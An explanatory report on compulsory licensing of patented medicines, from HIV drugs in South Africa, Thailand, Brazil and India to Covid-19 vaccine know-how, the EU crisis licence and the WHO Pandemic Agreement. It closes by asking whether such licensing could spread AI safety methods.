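In 1997 South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper. It allowed the health minister to authorise parallel imports, which are genuine branded drugs bought in a country where the patent holder sells them for less. It also required pharmacists to offer generics. Drug companies argued that the law's vague wording would also let the minister override patents. In February 1998 their trade association and about 40 companies sued, claiming that it violated South Africa's constitution and TRIPS.

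The American government sided with the companies. It put South Africa on a watch list of countries it accused of protecting intellectual property poorly, and withheld some trade benefits. AIDS activists responded by disrupting Vice-President Al Gore's presidential campaign in the summer of 1999, and that September the United States and South Africa announced they had settled the matter.

The lawsuit reached court in Pretoria in March 2001, when more than four million South Africans had HIV. The judge let the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, take part. Protests spread to other countries, and on 19 April the companies dropped the case and agreed to pay the government's legal costs.

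South Africa issued no compulsory licence before or after winning. Cheaper generics came partly through competition law. In October 2003 the country's competition authority found that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Boehringer Ingelheim had abused their market power, in part by refusing to license HIV drugs. The two companies settled that December, agreeing to license generic manufacturers for a royalty of no more than 5%.

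### The Doha Declaration and Article 31bis

According to Baker, the pressure on South Africa led African governments to demand that the WTO clarify what TRIPS allowed. They gained an advantage in October 2001, when anthrax attacks through the American post led the United States and Canada to consider overriding Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer cut the drug's price. Both countries then found it awkward to argue that African countries should not override patents on AIDS medicines.

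On 14 November 2001, WTO members adopted the *Doha Declaration*. It affirmed that each member may decide on what grounds to grant compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency, with HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as possible examples. Most of this was already implicit in Article 31, but the declaration made it harder to accuse a country of breaking the rules. Paragraph 6 recognised that countries without drug factories could have trouble using compulsory licences and called for "an expeditious solution" by the end of 2002.

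WTO members agreed on a temporary waiver in August 2003 and turned it into an amendment, Article 31bis, in 2005. The amendment came into force on 23 January 2017, after two-thirds of members had accepted it. *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that 25 members had still not accepted it.

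Article 31bis lifts the home-market rule for medicines, under strict conditions. The importing country must tell the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the least-developed countries, it must also state that it cannot make enough of the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the country normally has to issue its own compulsory licence.

The exporting country then licenses a company to make exactly the quantity requested, all of which must go to the importing country. The company must mark the product so that nobody can secretly resell it in a richer market, using special packaging, colours or shapes if this is practical and doesn't raise the price much. Before shipping, it must publish the quantities and markings online. The patent owner is paid in the exporting country, but the amount is based on what the drug is worth to the importing country.

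Governments can't challenge a proper Article 31bis licence through a "non-violation complaint", a claim that one country has deprived another of an expected benefit without breaking any rule. Ordinary compulsory licences have no such explicit protection and relied on a moratorium on all such complaints under TRIPS, which lapsed on 30 March 2026. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints remain unavailable until members agree on how they would work, but the United States and Switzerland have long disagreed. This uncertainty alone could make a cautious government hesitate to issue an ordinary licence.

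### Four licences and their prices

After Doha, several governments issued compulsory licences for HIV drugs, and some later did so for other diseases. The table shows approximate prices for a month's treatment under four of the best-known licences. Efavirenz is an HIV drug sold by the American company Merck, and sorafenib is Bayer's drug for kidney and liver cancer.

| Licence | Price before | Price of the generic | Royalty |
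|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand, efavirenz, 2006 | $38 | $18 | 0.5% |
| Brazil, efavirenz, 2007 | $48 | $14 | 1.5% |
| Canada for Rwanda, three HIV drugs in one tablet, 2007 | No comparable branded tablet | $12 | GSK waived its royalty |
| India, sorafenib, 2012 | $5,500 | $175 | 6%, later 7% |

The Indian licence reduced the price by about 97%, far more than the Thai and Brazilian ones. Merck had already lowered the price of efavirenz in developing countries, whereas Bayer was charging a price that few Indians could pay.

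#### Thailand

Thailand issued a government-use licence for efavirenz in November 2006 and two more in January 2007, for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and Sanofi's heart drug clopidogrel. It added licences for several cancer drugs in 2008. Igbokwe and Tosato report that the government set royalties of 0.5% to 2% without first negotiating with the patent owners. It could lawfully skip the negotiations because the drugs were for use in public hospitals.

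Abbott withdrew its applications to sell several new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration. Sanofi threatened to sue the Indian company supplying generic clopidogrel. The European Commission questioned in a letter whether the licences were lawful, but two days later the European Parliament passed a resolution supporting countries that used such powers.

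In 2007 the United States moved Thailand to its "Priority Watch List" and ended duty-free treatment for some of its exports, including gold jewellery. Igbokwe and Tosato describe this as a sanction. The licences may not have been the only reason, because Congress had recently told the government to end some of these benefits for highly competitive exports.

Inthira Yamabhai and colleagues, most of them at a Thai government research programme, tried to measure the effects of the licences in 2011. They estimated that about 84,000 more patients would get the licensed drugs over five years. Exports of the three products that lost duty-free treatment fell, but Thailand's total exports rose, and the researchers found no link between the licences and foreign investment. The retaliation therefore did some harm, but a middle-income country with many exports could bear it. A small country that depended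 on one or two products could have suffered much more.

#### Brazil

Brazil began giving patients free HIV drugs in 1996 and had state laboratories that could make some of them. In 2001 it threatened to issue compulsory licences for Merck's efavirenz and Roche's nelfinavir. Merck cut its price by more than half, and Roche cut its price by a further 40% after the health minister announced that a licence was coming. The United States had complained to the WTO about Brazil's patent law earlier that year but dropped the case in June.

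By 2007 Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 a tablet for the HIV drug efavirenz. Merck offered a 30% discount, but Indian companies were selling generic versions for less than half the discounted price. In May Brazil's president signed a compulsory licence. Brazil imported generics at first and planned to make its own.

The state laboratory Farmanguinhos did not deliver its first tablets until early 2009. The patent described the drug, but the laboratory and its Brazilian suppliers had to work out how to produce it reliably in large quantities. The licence could therefore be used much sooner by a foreign manufacturer that already knew how to make the drug than by a domestic one that had to learn.

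#### India

In March 2012 India's patent office let the local company Natco make sorafenib. Natco had asked Bayer for a licence in 2010 without success. The office gave three reasons: Bayer supplied only about 2% of the patients who needed the drug, charged a price that was not reasonably affordable, and imported the drug instead of making it in India. The office capped Natco's price and required the company to give the drug free to at least 600 patients a year.

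Bayer appealed and lost in every court, although an appeals board raised the royalty from 6% to 7%. American officials criticised the decision but imposed no trade sanctions over it. India's patent office rejected the next two serious applications for such licences, for a leukaemia drug and a diabetes drug, because the applicants had not met the legal conditions.

### Canada's shipments to Rwanda

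In 2004, Canada became one of the first countries to write the export system into its own law. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, then asked Canadian companies to make a tablet combining three HIV drugs. Apotex, a generic manufacturer, agreed, and by 2006 it had developed the tablet and obtained Canadian approval, but it had no country to send it to.

Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Canada issued the licence two months later. Apotex won Rwanda's order at 19.5 US cents a tablet, about half the price it had first quoted, and shipped the tablets in September 2008 and September 2009.

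The formal exchange between the WTO, Rwanda and Canada took about two months out of more than four years. Most of the four years went to developing the tablet, getting approval, finding a buyer and arranging production. Canadian law added obstacles that TRIPS didn't require. It limited each licence to two years and to drugs on an official list, and it required exports to meet Canadian standards even if the importing country had its own.

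Apotex later blamed the "complexity of the process" for many of the delays and said it would not go through it again. No other company has successfully used the system.

### Why governments rarely use export licences

Other attempts failed before any medicine was shipped. Igbokwe and Tosato report that Ghana considered importing HIV drugs this way in 2005 but bought them on the open market instead. In 2008 Nepal asked for the cancer drug erlotinib. Natco applied for an Indian licence to supply it but withdrew after the patent owner sued. Bolivia's request for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021 also produced no exports.

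Many activists blame the lack of export licences on fear of retaliation. Igbokwe and Tosato condemn the retaliation against Thailand but doubt this explanation, because domestic licences carry a similar risk and governments use them regularly. They cite Kyung-Bok Son and Tae-Jin Lee, who found 108 attempts to license medicines in 27 countries between 1995 and 2018. American retaliation has also become milder since the early 2000s. The argument is persuasive for countries such as Brazil and Thailand, but less so for a very poor country that depends on American aid. Such countries are the most likely to need imports, and they may never make an attempt that researchers can count.

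Trade agreements may be another obstacle. US agreements with Jordan, Singapore and Australia limit the grounds on which a government may issue a compulsory licence, and those with Singapore and Australia also bar it from forcing a patent owner to share know-how. But Igbokwe and Tosato point out that later US agreements, such as those with Peru and South Korea, contain no such limits on export licences, and that most countries able to export medicines have passed laws allowing these licences.

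They put more weight on the procedure, and most of all on the cost. A company must work out how to make the drug, usually without the patent owner's help, and may need approval in both countries. It must also pay for special packaging and perhaps the royalty. It can make only the quantity requested, so it may never produce enough to lower its unit costs.

If all this preparation cost $3 million, it would add about 19 cents to the cost of each of Rwanda's 15.6 million tablets, almost the whole price that Apotex received. It would add only about 2 cents per tablet to an order ten times as large. An executive at the Indian company Cipla said that Rwanda's order was smaller than what Cipla made in a month.

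The patent owner can also cut its price or donate the drug after the generic company has spent the money, and it can learn when to do so from the public notifications to the WTO. A price cut is good for patients in the importing country, but a generic company that expects one has little reason to take part.

Igbokwe and Tosato suggest that countries pool their orders. Article 31bis lets a member of a regional trade agreement re-export a licensed medicine to other developing members with the same health problem, if at least half of the agreement's members are least-developed countries. The East African Community would qualify. Pooling would help with costs but would not stop the patent owner from undercutting the generic.

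The system may also have gone unused because few countries needed it for the early HIV drugs. Indian companies could export copies of those drugs without a licence, and Ghana's purchase on the open market fits this explanation. The explanation works less well for newer medicines, because India grants patents on them.

### What brought HIV drug prices down

A year's treatment with three HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per person in 2000. By late 2001 Indian companies were offering it for $295. Compulsory licences cannot have caused this fall directly, because no developing country had yet used one to obtain HIV drugs. In *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*, Li and Guo (2025) attribute the price drop to competition from generics and public pressure.

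Generic competition was probably the most important cause. In February 2001 Cipla offered the three drugs to MSF for $350 a year, and branded companies soon announced large discounts for Africa. India's delay in granting patents on medicines made this competition possible. Brenda Waning and colleagues found that Indian generics made up more than 80% of the HIV drugs that donors bought for developing countries between 2003 and 2008.

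The effects of activism and competition are hard to separate. MSF negotiated Cipla's price and publicised it, and the protests over South Africa made it damaging for companies to defend their patents in poor countries. But without Indian factories, the protesters would have had no $350 alternative to point to.

Threats of a compulsory licence lowered prices in some middle-income countries, as Brazil's did in 2001. Of the 108 attempts that Son and Lee counted, 53 led to a compulsory licence, 34 got the government a better deal without overriding the patent (18 discounts and 16 voluntary licences), and 21 achieved nothing. These figures probably overstate how often threats succeed, since a government that gives up quietly leaves little evidence. Brazil's threats were also unusually credible because it had laboratories that could make drugs.

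The licences that governments issued had a narrower effect, and mattered most for newer drugs in countries too rich to get the discounts that companies gave to Africa. Li and Guo cite a study by Reed Beall and colleagues, which found that in 63% of cases, HIV drugs cost more under compulsory licences than international buyers were paying for them. This is good evidence that local production under a licence can be a poor bargain. It does not show that the licences failed, because Brazil and Thailand could not always buy at those international prices. Both paid less than they had before, which is the better comparison for them.

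Donor money arrived too late to explain why prices collapsed in 2000 and 2001. The Global Fund, which finances treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, began work in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR followed in 2003. Their large, regular orders gave generic companies a reason to expand, and prices kept falling, to less than $45 a year for a better combination in 2023. PEPFAR at first bought mostly branded drugs, but the generic share of its purchases rose from about 15% in 2005 to 89% in 2008. Donors also paid for most of the treatment in the poorest countries, where many people could not afford even $295.

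Compulsory licences became less common after 2010. Baker links this to the then-new Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates voluntary licences, but notes that these often exclude upper-middle-income countries. Colombia issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2024.

### Whether compulsory licences discourage research

Drug companies argue that compulsory licences harm future patients. Developing a new medicine costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, counting failures, while copying one is usually much cheaper. If governments can let others make a successful drug for a royalty of 1%, investors may put their money elsewhere. The American industry association PhRMA adds that Americans should not have to pay for the whole world's research.

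Companies develop more drugs when they expect to earn more. Pierre Dubois and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a market 1% larger leads to about 0.23% more new drugs. As a rough guide, suppose that licences in developing countries cost the industry 1% of its expected worldwide revenue. If it would otherwise launch 50 new drugs a year, it would launch about one fewer every nine years. That loss is real, but small compared with treatment for tens of thousands of people. The loss would be far larger if the United States and Europe routinely issued such licences, since they provide most of the industry's income.

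Margaret Kyle and Anita McGahan found in 2012 that new patent protection in developing countries had not led companies to do more research on diseases found mainly in poor countries. If patents there provided little incentive for this research, compulsory licences would have done little to discourage it, even though it has no rich market to rely on.

Direct studies of compulsory licences have not found the damage that the industry predicts. Colleen Chien examined six cases in which American authorities had made companies license drug patents, and she found no general decline in the companies' later inventions. The sample was small, and in most of the cases the companies could not have foreseen the licensing order when they did the research. A policy of licensing every important drug might have a larger effect because companies would plan for it.

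The largest studies cover the First World War, when the United States seized German chemical patents and licensed them to American companies. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors later patented about 20% more in the affected areas. The increase took years to appear, probably because the companies had to learn to use the technology. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser found that German patenting also rose, by about 28%, in the licensed fields. More competition may have pushed German companies to invent more. But the licences came from an unexpected war, so these results are weak evidence of how companies respond when they can anticipate compulsory licensing.

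The evidence is stronger for a different worry, that companies will be slower to sell new drugs where patent protection is weak. Iain Cockburn, Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman studied 642 drugs in 76 countries and found that stronger patents led to earlier launches, while price controls delayed them. Abbott's withdrawal of its new medicines from Thailand was a deliberate response of this kind. A government considering a licence therefore has to weigh cheaper access to one drug against possible delays to the next, especially if no generic company could supply the new one.

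## Covid-19 vaccines and the transfer of manufacturing knowledge

Indian companies could copy most HIV pills without help, but few companies anywhere knew how to make the new Covid-19 vaccines. By late October 2021, high-income countries had given 133 doses per 100 people and low-income countries only four, according to an open letter from the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) and other leaders, quoted in Medicines Law & Policy's *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (2025). The legal argument over this gap was mostly about patents, but new manufacturers lacked other things too.

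### What a factory needs besides permission

The vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow the instructions and make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. A factory makes such a vaccine in five main steps:

1. Grow a ring of DNA, called a plasmid, in bacteria and purify it.
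2. Use enzymes to copy the DNA into mRNA.
3. Remove the leftover DNA and any faulty mRNA.
4. Mix the mRNA with four kinds of fatty molecule, or lipid, which close around it in tiny particles and carry it into cells.
5. Filter the liquid and put it into sterile vials.

Patents and scientific papers outline these steps. They are much less likely to cover what engineers learn by running the process, such as how to keep the particles the same size when a factory mixes hundreds of litres instead of a few millilitres, or which small change in purification ruins a batch.

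A new manufacturer also needed materials and equipment. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in May 2021 that the company's vaccine required 280 materials and components from 19 countries. Few companies made the special lipids in large quantities, and manufacturers everywhere were competing for filters and the sterile plastic bags that line mixing tanks.

Finally, a regulator had to approve the vaccine. The maker of a generic pill can usually rely on the original company's trials if it shows that its pill delivers the same chemical in the same way. Vaccines are harder to compare, because small differences in production can change them. In 2021 the EU's medicines regulator approved AstraZeneca's vaccine but not the version made under licence in India, because it had not assessed the Indian factory. A company copying a vaccine without the owner's help would have needed much more evidence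 of its own.

BioNTech's experience gives a rough idea of the shortest time needed to set up mRNA vaccine production at another factory. The company took over a working factory in Marburg, Germany, along with its trained staff, at the end of October 2020. The factory started making mRNA in February 2021, and European regulators approved it in late March. The process took five months even though BioNTech already had the know-how, the suppliers and the trial data.

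### From the waiver proposal to the WTO decision

On 2 October 2020, two months before Britain approved the first mRNA vaccine, India and South Africa asked the WTO for a TRIPS waiver, a temporary suspension of some TRIPS obligations. Their request, published as the WTO's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2020), covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets for anything used to prevent, contain or treat Covid-19. The waiver would have lasted until most of the world's population was immune.

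Supporters of a waiver argued that nobody would invest in a new factory while a patent owner could shut it down. Drug companies replied that patents were not what limited production. Bourla warned that a waiver would set off a scramble for raw materials, in which inexperienced companies would take supplies from experienced ones. This was a serious objection in early 2021, when materials were short, but it did not rule out building more capacity for later.

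In May 2021 the United States announced that it would support a waiver for vaccines only. Later that month, the African Group, Indonesia and other co-sponsors revised their request. The WTO's *Waiver from Certain Provisions of the TRIPS Agreement* (2021), the revised text, set a minimum duration of three years and specified that the waiver covered materials, components and methods of manufacture. The EU instead wanted to make compulsory licences easier to use. The United States, the EU, India and South Africa then negotiated a compromise, which led to the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), adopted on 17 June 2022.

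| | What the sponsors asked for | What members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Vaccines, treatments, tests, protective equipment and other devices | Vaccines |
| Rights | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Patents, including those on ingredients and processes |
| Who could use it | All WTO members | Developing-country members |
| Exports | No limit | Any share of production, but only to other eligible members |
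| Payment to the owner | None required | Adequate payment, which could reflect a humanitarian purpose |
| Duration | At least three years, until the emergency ended | Five years, unless members extend it |

The decision mostly confirmed powers that governments already had under Article 31 of TRIPS, such as issuing a compulsory licence by executive order. SIPLA's *Position Statement of 5 July 2022 on the Decision of the WTO*, from a Max Planck Institute project on intellectual property, concluded that lifting the home-market rule was the only substantive change. Even that change was limited, because the decision encouraged developing countries that could already make Covid-19 vaccines to promise not to use it. This clause was aimed mainly at China, but it discouraged the countries best placed to export.

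The decision did nothing about know-how, and the original proposal would have done little more. Suspending the duty to protect trade secrets would have let a government demand a company's production records without breaking TRIPS, but the government would still have needed a national law authorising the demand and a way to enforce it. Moderna had no factory in India or South Africa, so neither country could easily have forced it to hand anything over. The original proposal might have helped in a smaller way, by letting an Indian company hire people who knew the process without facing a trade-secrets claim in India, though those people could still have faced one in the United States.

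### Whether any country used the decision

*COVID-19 Diagnostics and Therapeutics* (Downing, Stone and colleagues, 2023), a report for the US International Trade Commission, found that no government had used a compulsory licence to gain access to a Covid-19 vaccine patent by September 2023 (quoted in IPWatchdog, *ITC Report on TRIPS COVID IP Waiver Extension Plays it Safe*, 2023). No government is publicly known to have used the TRIPS waiver decision since, and it expires in June 2027.

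This is weak evidence about what an early, broad waiver would have achieved. By June 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use, and India's largest producer had already stopped making its main Covid-19 vaccine for lack of orders. A country seeking a licence then would have been paying to enter a shrinking market.

A decision on treatments would probably have been more useful. Some of the main treatments were pills, which generic companies know how to copy, and Medicines Law & Policy argues that compulsory licences suited treatments much better than vaccines. Drug companies had voluntarily licensed several treatments, but the licences excluded many countries. According to the commission's report, those licences let generic companies offer at least one of four treatments to only 14.7% of people in upper-middle-income countries.

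WTO members had given themselves until December 2022 to decide whether to include treatments and tests. On 16 December the US trade representative asked for the commission's study. Geneva Health Files' *A Wait In Vain?* says this request delayed the decision by a year. The study appeared in October 2023, and in February 2024 the WTO's TRIPS Council reported that members could not agree. KEI, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, notes in *WTO charts a course for addressing the role of IP* that a draft of the report had called the discussions "exhausted", but the final version left the word out because some members objected.

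### Three routes to a second manufacturer

While the WTO was negotiating, companies and the WHO tried to expand production in other ways. AstraZeneca gave other manufacturers permission and know-how, Moderna gave only permission, and a South African company set out to develop the know-how without the original manufacturers' help.

| Route | Start | What the new manufacturer received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
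| AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute of India | June 2020 | A licence, starting materials and help with the process | More than a billion doses by the end of 2021 |
| Moderna's patent promise | October 2020 | A promise not to sue | No copy known to have reached the market |
| The WHO's mRNA hub | June 2021 | Public information, outside experts and donor money | A laboratory-scale vaccine within six months, but no approved vaccine by September 2024 |

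#### AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute

Oxford University scientists developed a vaccine that uses a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, and AstraZeneca took charge of producing it. In June 2020 AstraZeneca licensed the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, to supply a billion doses to low- and middle-income countries. The institute also received the cells and virus used to start each batch, written procedures, and advice from people who had developed the process.

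The companies had aimed for 400 million doses by the end of 2020, but the institute had made only about 50 million when India approved the vaccine in January 2021. Its total passed a billion that November.

The institute had other advantages besides know-how. It already had large factories and experienced staff, and the vaccine grows in tanks of living cells, much as some older vaccines do. The Gates Foundation also put up $300 million in 2020 to help the institute produce Covid-19 vaccines before regulators had approved them. A company without any of this would have taken longer, even with AstraZeneca's full cooperation.

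Brazil is a useful comparison because it involved the same vaccine and the same owner. The state vaccine maker Bio-Manguinhos began by filling vials with imported vaccine. It signed a contract for the rest of the technology in June 2021 and delivered its first doses made entirely in Brazil about eight months later, in February 2022.

#### Moderna's promise

On 8 October 2020, Moderna announced that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making Covid-19 vaccines while the pandemic continued. The promise removed one legal risk immediately, without any negotiation at the WTO. But Moderna did not offer to teach anyone its process, and it could not make promises about other companies' patents. In 2022 two companies sued Moderna, claiming that its lipid particles infringed their patents.

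In March 2022, Moderna narrowed the promise to cover only vaccines made for 92 low- and middle-income countries, a list that left out South Africa and Brazil. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, but not over doses meant for the 92 countries or sold before the change. A company planning a factory would have needed to know its legal position years ahead, so it could not rely on a promise that Moderna could narrow after 17 months.

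#### The mRNA hub in South Africa

The WHO chose Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach the process to manufacturers in other developing countries. Its partners were the local vaccine company Biovac and the South African Medical Research Council. The Medicines Patent Pool handled the legal work and raised the money.

For *'Our project, your problem?'*, Herder and Benavides (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on the programme or in related fields. They found that the original budget assumed an established manufacturer would teach Afrigen the process. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and the German company CureVac all declined. "They didn't even want to talk," said Petro Terblanche, Afrigen's chief executive.

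Afrigen therefore modelled its vaccine on Moderna's, because plenty of information about it was public. A laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand used published information to design the plasmid. Afrigen bought a mixing machine from a Canadian company that also sold a ready-made blend of lipids. Afrigen had a vaccine within six months, and its scientific director, Caryn Fenner, wondered "what was all the hype about".

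That success suggests that companies exaggerated how hard it was to copy an mRNA vaccine in a laboratory. But *From lab to mass production* gives much of the credit to advice from outside experts, including American government scientists who had done early research on mRNA vaccines. From March 2022 a US government laboratory also trained Afrigen's staff. So Afrigen relied on know-how as well as documents, although the know-how came from publicly funded scientists and not from the vaccine's manufacturers.

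Turning the laboratory vaccine into one that people could use took much longer. Afrigen replaced its first mixing machine because it cost too much to run. A laboratory in Marseille compared the vaccine with Moderna's and Pfizer's in hamsters, partly because outsiders would be more likely to believe its results than Afrigen's. Meanwhile, demand for Covid-19 vaccines fell, and the hub's partners turned to tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases.

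Money was another constraint. By early 2024 donors had committed $117 million to the whole programme and paid $89 million of it, while the US government had given Moderna $955 million just to develop its vaccine. Some of the money came with conditions. Germany paid for a staff position that only German or French citizens could hold, and Afrigen never managed to fill it.

The hub's contracts require manufacturers to share their improvements with one another without royalties, so that a discovery in one country is available to the rest. Thirteen of the 15 manufacturers had signed by March 2024. Bio-Manguinhos had not, because its agreement with AstraZeneca was exclusive. A voluntary transfer can thus make it harder for the recipient to share knowledge with others.

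### Why few companies joined the WHO's technology pool

The hub was meant to be part of a larger scheme, the Covid-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP). The WHO and Costa Rica launched C-TAP in May 2020 so that companies could license their patents, data and know-how to manufacturers anywhere. Bourla called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous" that month. The main vaccine companies did not join. Herder and Benavides report that WHO officials moved the hub out of C-TAP as industry opposition grew.

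The pool eventually received a few contributions, mostly from public institutions. A Spanish research agency licensed an antibody test in 2021, and the US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 technologies in 2022, including a stabilised virus protein used in several vaccines. The first vaccine company to join was Taiwan's Medigen, in August 2023, three months after the WHO had declared the emergency over.

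A successful company had little to gain from joining. It would have given up control over who made its vaccine and where those manufacturers sold it, and it could have helped future competitors make other mRNA products. A company that wanted to expand production could choose its own partners, as AstraZeneca did, and keep the right to refuse everyone else.

In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer licensed their Covid-19 pills through the Medicines Patent Pool, which let them exclude richer markets. This suggests that the companies objected less to pooling than to losing control of their most profitable markets and of manufacturing knowledge they could use again.

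### Restrictions on exports

Licences and know-how could not help patients abroad if a government kept the finished doses at home. When infections rose sharply in India in March 2021, the government largely stopped the Serum Institute's exports. COVAX, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, had relied heavily on the institute and soon fell far behind its delivery schedule. Exports did not resume properly until that autumn. AstraZeneca's licence had enabled the institute to make the vaccine, but it had also concentrated much of the production for poor countries in one place.

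Richer producers restricted exports too. From January 2021 the EU required companies to get permission before exporting Covid-19 vaccines, and in March Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The EU let most other shipments leave, so the system caused more uncertainty than shortage.

Restrictions on materials could slow a factory that had everything else it needed. The US government used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make suppliers fill its own vaccine orders first. Foreign customers had to wait for filters and other supplies, even though the US had not banned their export. In April 2021, the Serum Institute's chief executive publicly appealed to President Biden to release raw materials, and the United States agreed later that month to send some. A TRIPS waiver would not have affected these restrictions, because they did not depend on intellectual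 property.

### The EU's crisis licences

During the pandemic, each EU country could issue compulsory licences only for its own territory. This was awkward for a product like Pfizer's vaccine, whose production in Europe crossed several borders. Regulation 2025/2645 created a single licence that can cover the whole EU. It took effect on 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*.

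The licence is a last resort, for when voluntary agreements cannot secure products needed in a crisis. According to a European Parliament summary, it can cover patents, published patent applications and some related rights, but not defence products.

The EU can issue a compulsory licence only after declaring a crisis under one of the emergency laws listed in the regulation's annex. OBI, the Greek patent office, gives a health crisis as an example. A high price or a slow supplier alone therefore could not justify an EU licence, although it could justify an ordinary compulsory licence.

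The regulation does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets. Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU’s agreement on crisis licensing bill*, described the final text as a win for companies such as Pfizer and Moderna. A factory in Spain with an EU licence for an mRNA vaccine would be in much the same position as Afrigen. It would be free to make the vaccine but would have to work out how to do so.

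Article 13 might give the factory some help, because it forbids both the owner and the licensee from doing anything that could undermine the licensing process. ECTA (2025), a European association of intellectual property practitioners, asked whether a licensee could use this clause to demand know-how if the patent is useless without it. A court would probably hesitate to read it that way, since lawmakers deliberately excluded a duty to disclose. The threat of a licence could still persuade a company to help voluntarily, as Brazil's threats led drug companies to cut their prices.

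### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

WHO members tried to deal with know-how more directly in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. Developing countries wanted governments to be able to compel companies to share manufacturing knowledge in an emergency, including across borders. The EU, with strong support from Germany, wanted the text to define technology transfer as voluntary.

The Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes this as the last unresolved point in the negotiations. Delegates broke off on the morning of Saturday 12 April after more than 24 hours of continuous talks, and settled the point in the early hours of the following Wednesday.

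Negotiators of the pandemic agreement settled the wording on technology transfer with a footnote. The text published by the WHO (2025) refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", which the footnote defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms". The footnote adds that this does not affect countries' rights and duties under other agreements. A government that can already compel disclosure under its own law and TRIPS therefore keeps that power, but the agreement gives it no new one.

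Under Article 11 of the agreement, governments should promote technology transfer, license the health technologies they own and encourage private companies to do the same. During a pandemic emergency, they should also encourage manufacturers to share production information. Most of these duties apply only "as appropriate". Governments also promise to respect one another's lawful use of compulsory licences, which could make retaliation like that against Thailand harder to justify.

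Article 12 may be more effective because it would rely on contracts. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency and donate at least half of that. Their contracts could also include licences for manufacturers in developing countries and transfers of know-how.

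Companies have a reason to take part in this exchange only if they need the system to get the pathogen data. In January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had posted online, without needing a sample of the virus. African countries have therefore proposed keeping pathogen data under national or regional control and requiring manufacturers to sign a contract before using it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That would strengthen countries' bargaining position, but it could slow down researchers who now download sequences freely.

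Members still have to agree on these rules, which will form an annex to the agreement. They missed their original target of May 2026. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. In November a co-chair of the talks reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

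Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States, home to Moderna and Pfizer, left the WHO in January 2026 and is unlikely to ratify the agreement.

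## Whether compulsory licensing could move an AI safety method

Compulsory licences helped Thailand and Brazil get cheaper HIV drugs, but no government is known to have used one to make a Covid-19 vaccine. A company that already made pills mainly needed permission, whereas a company new to mRNA also needed someone to teach it the process. A competent team can rebuild some AI safety methods from a published description, but would need similar teaching for others.

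Applied to AI safety, the argument from medicines has five premises:

1. An exclusive right is stopping a developer from using a safety method.
2. A government can lift that right.
3. The developer can then make the method work.
4. The developer wants to use it.
5. The benefit is greater than the harm to future research and to security.

No prominent author appears to have argued that compulsory licensing could spread AI safety methods. WillPearson (2024), in *Intellectual property of AI and existential risk in general?*, asked on an online forum whether anyone was studying which intellectual property laws suit technologies that could cause or prevent catastrophes. None of the replies suggested compulsory licences. *How to troll for good* considers governing AI with the tactics of patent trolls, firms that make money by suing over patents. Vendrov and Kozak, in *A Viral License for AI Safety*,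 model their idea on a software licence that requires anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to release the whole program on the same terms. Both ideas depend on an owner choosing to use its rights, while a compulsory licence overrides the owner.

Compulsory licensing has entered AI policy as a way to give developers access to training material. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* (2025), an Indian government paper proposed requiring copyright owners to let AI developers train on their work in return for a share of revenue. The proposal would not make developers share their safety methods.

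### How well the premises fit AI safety

Exclusive rights rarely seem to keep developers from using a safety method. No patent is publicly known to have done so, and most AI patents cover only the inventor's home country. Meta's apparent exclusion of EU companies from Llama Guard 4 comes from its terms of use, so a compulsory patent licence would not remove it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which created the EU-wide crisis licence, would not help either, because it leaves copyright law unchanged.

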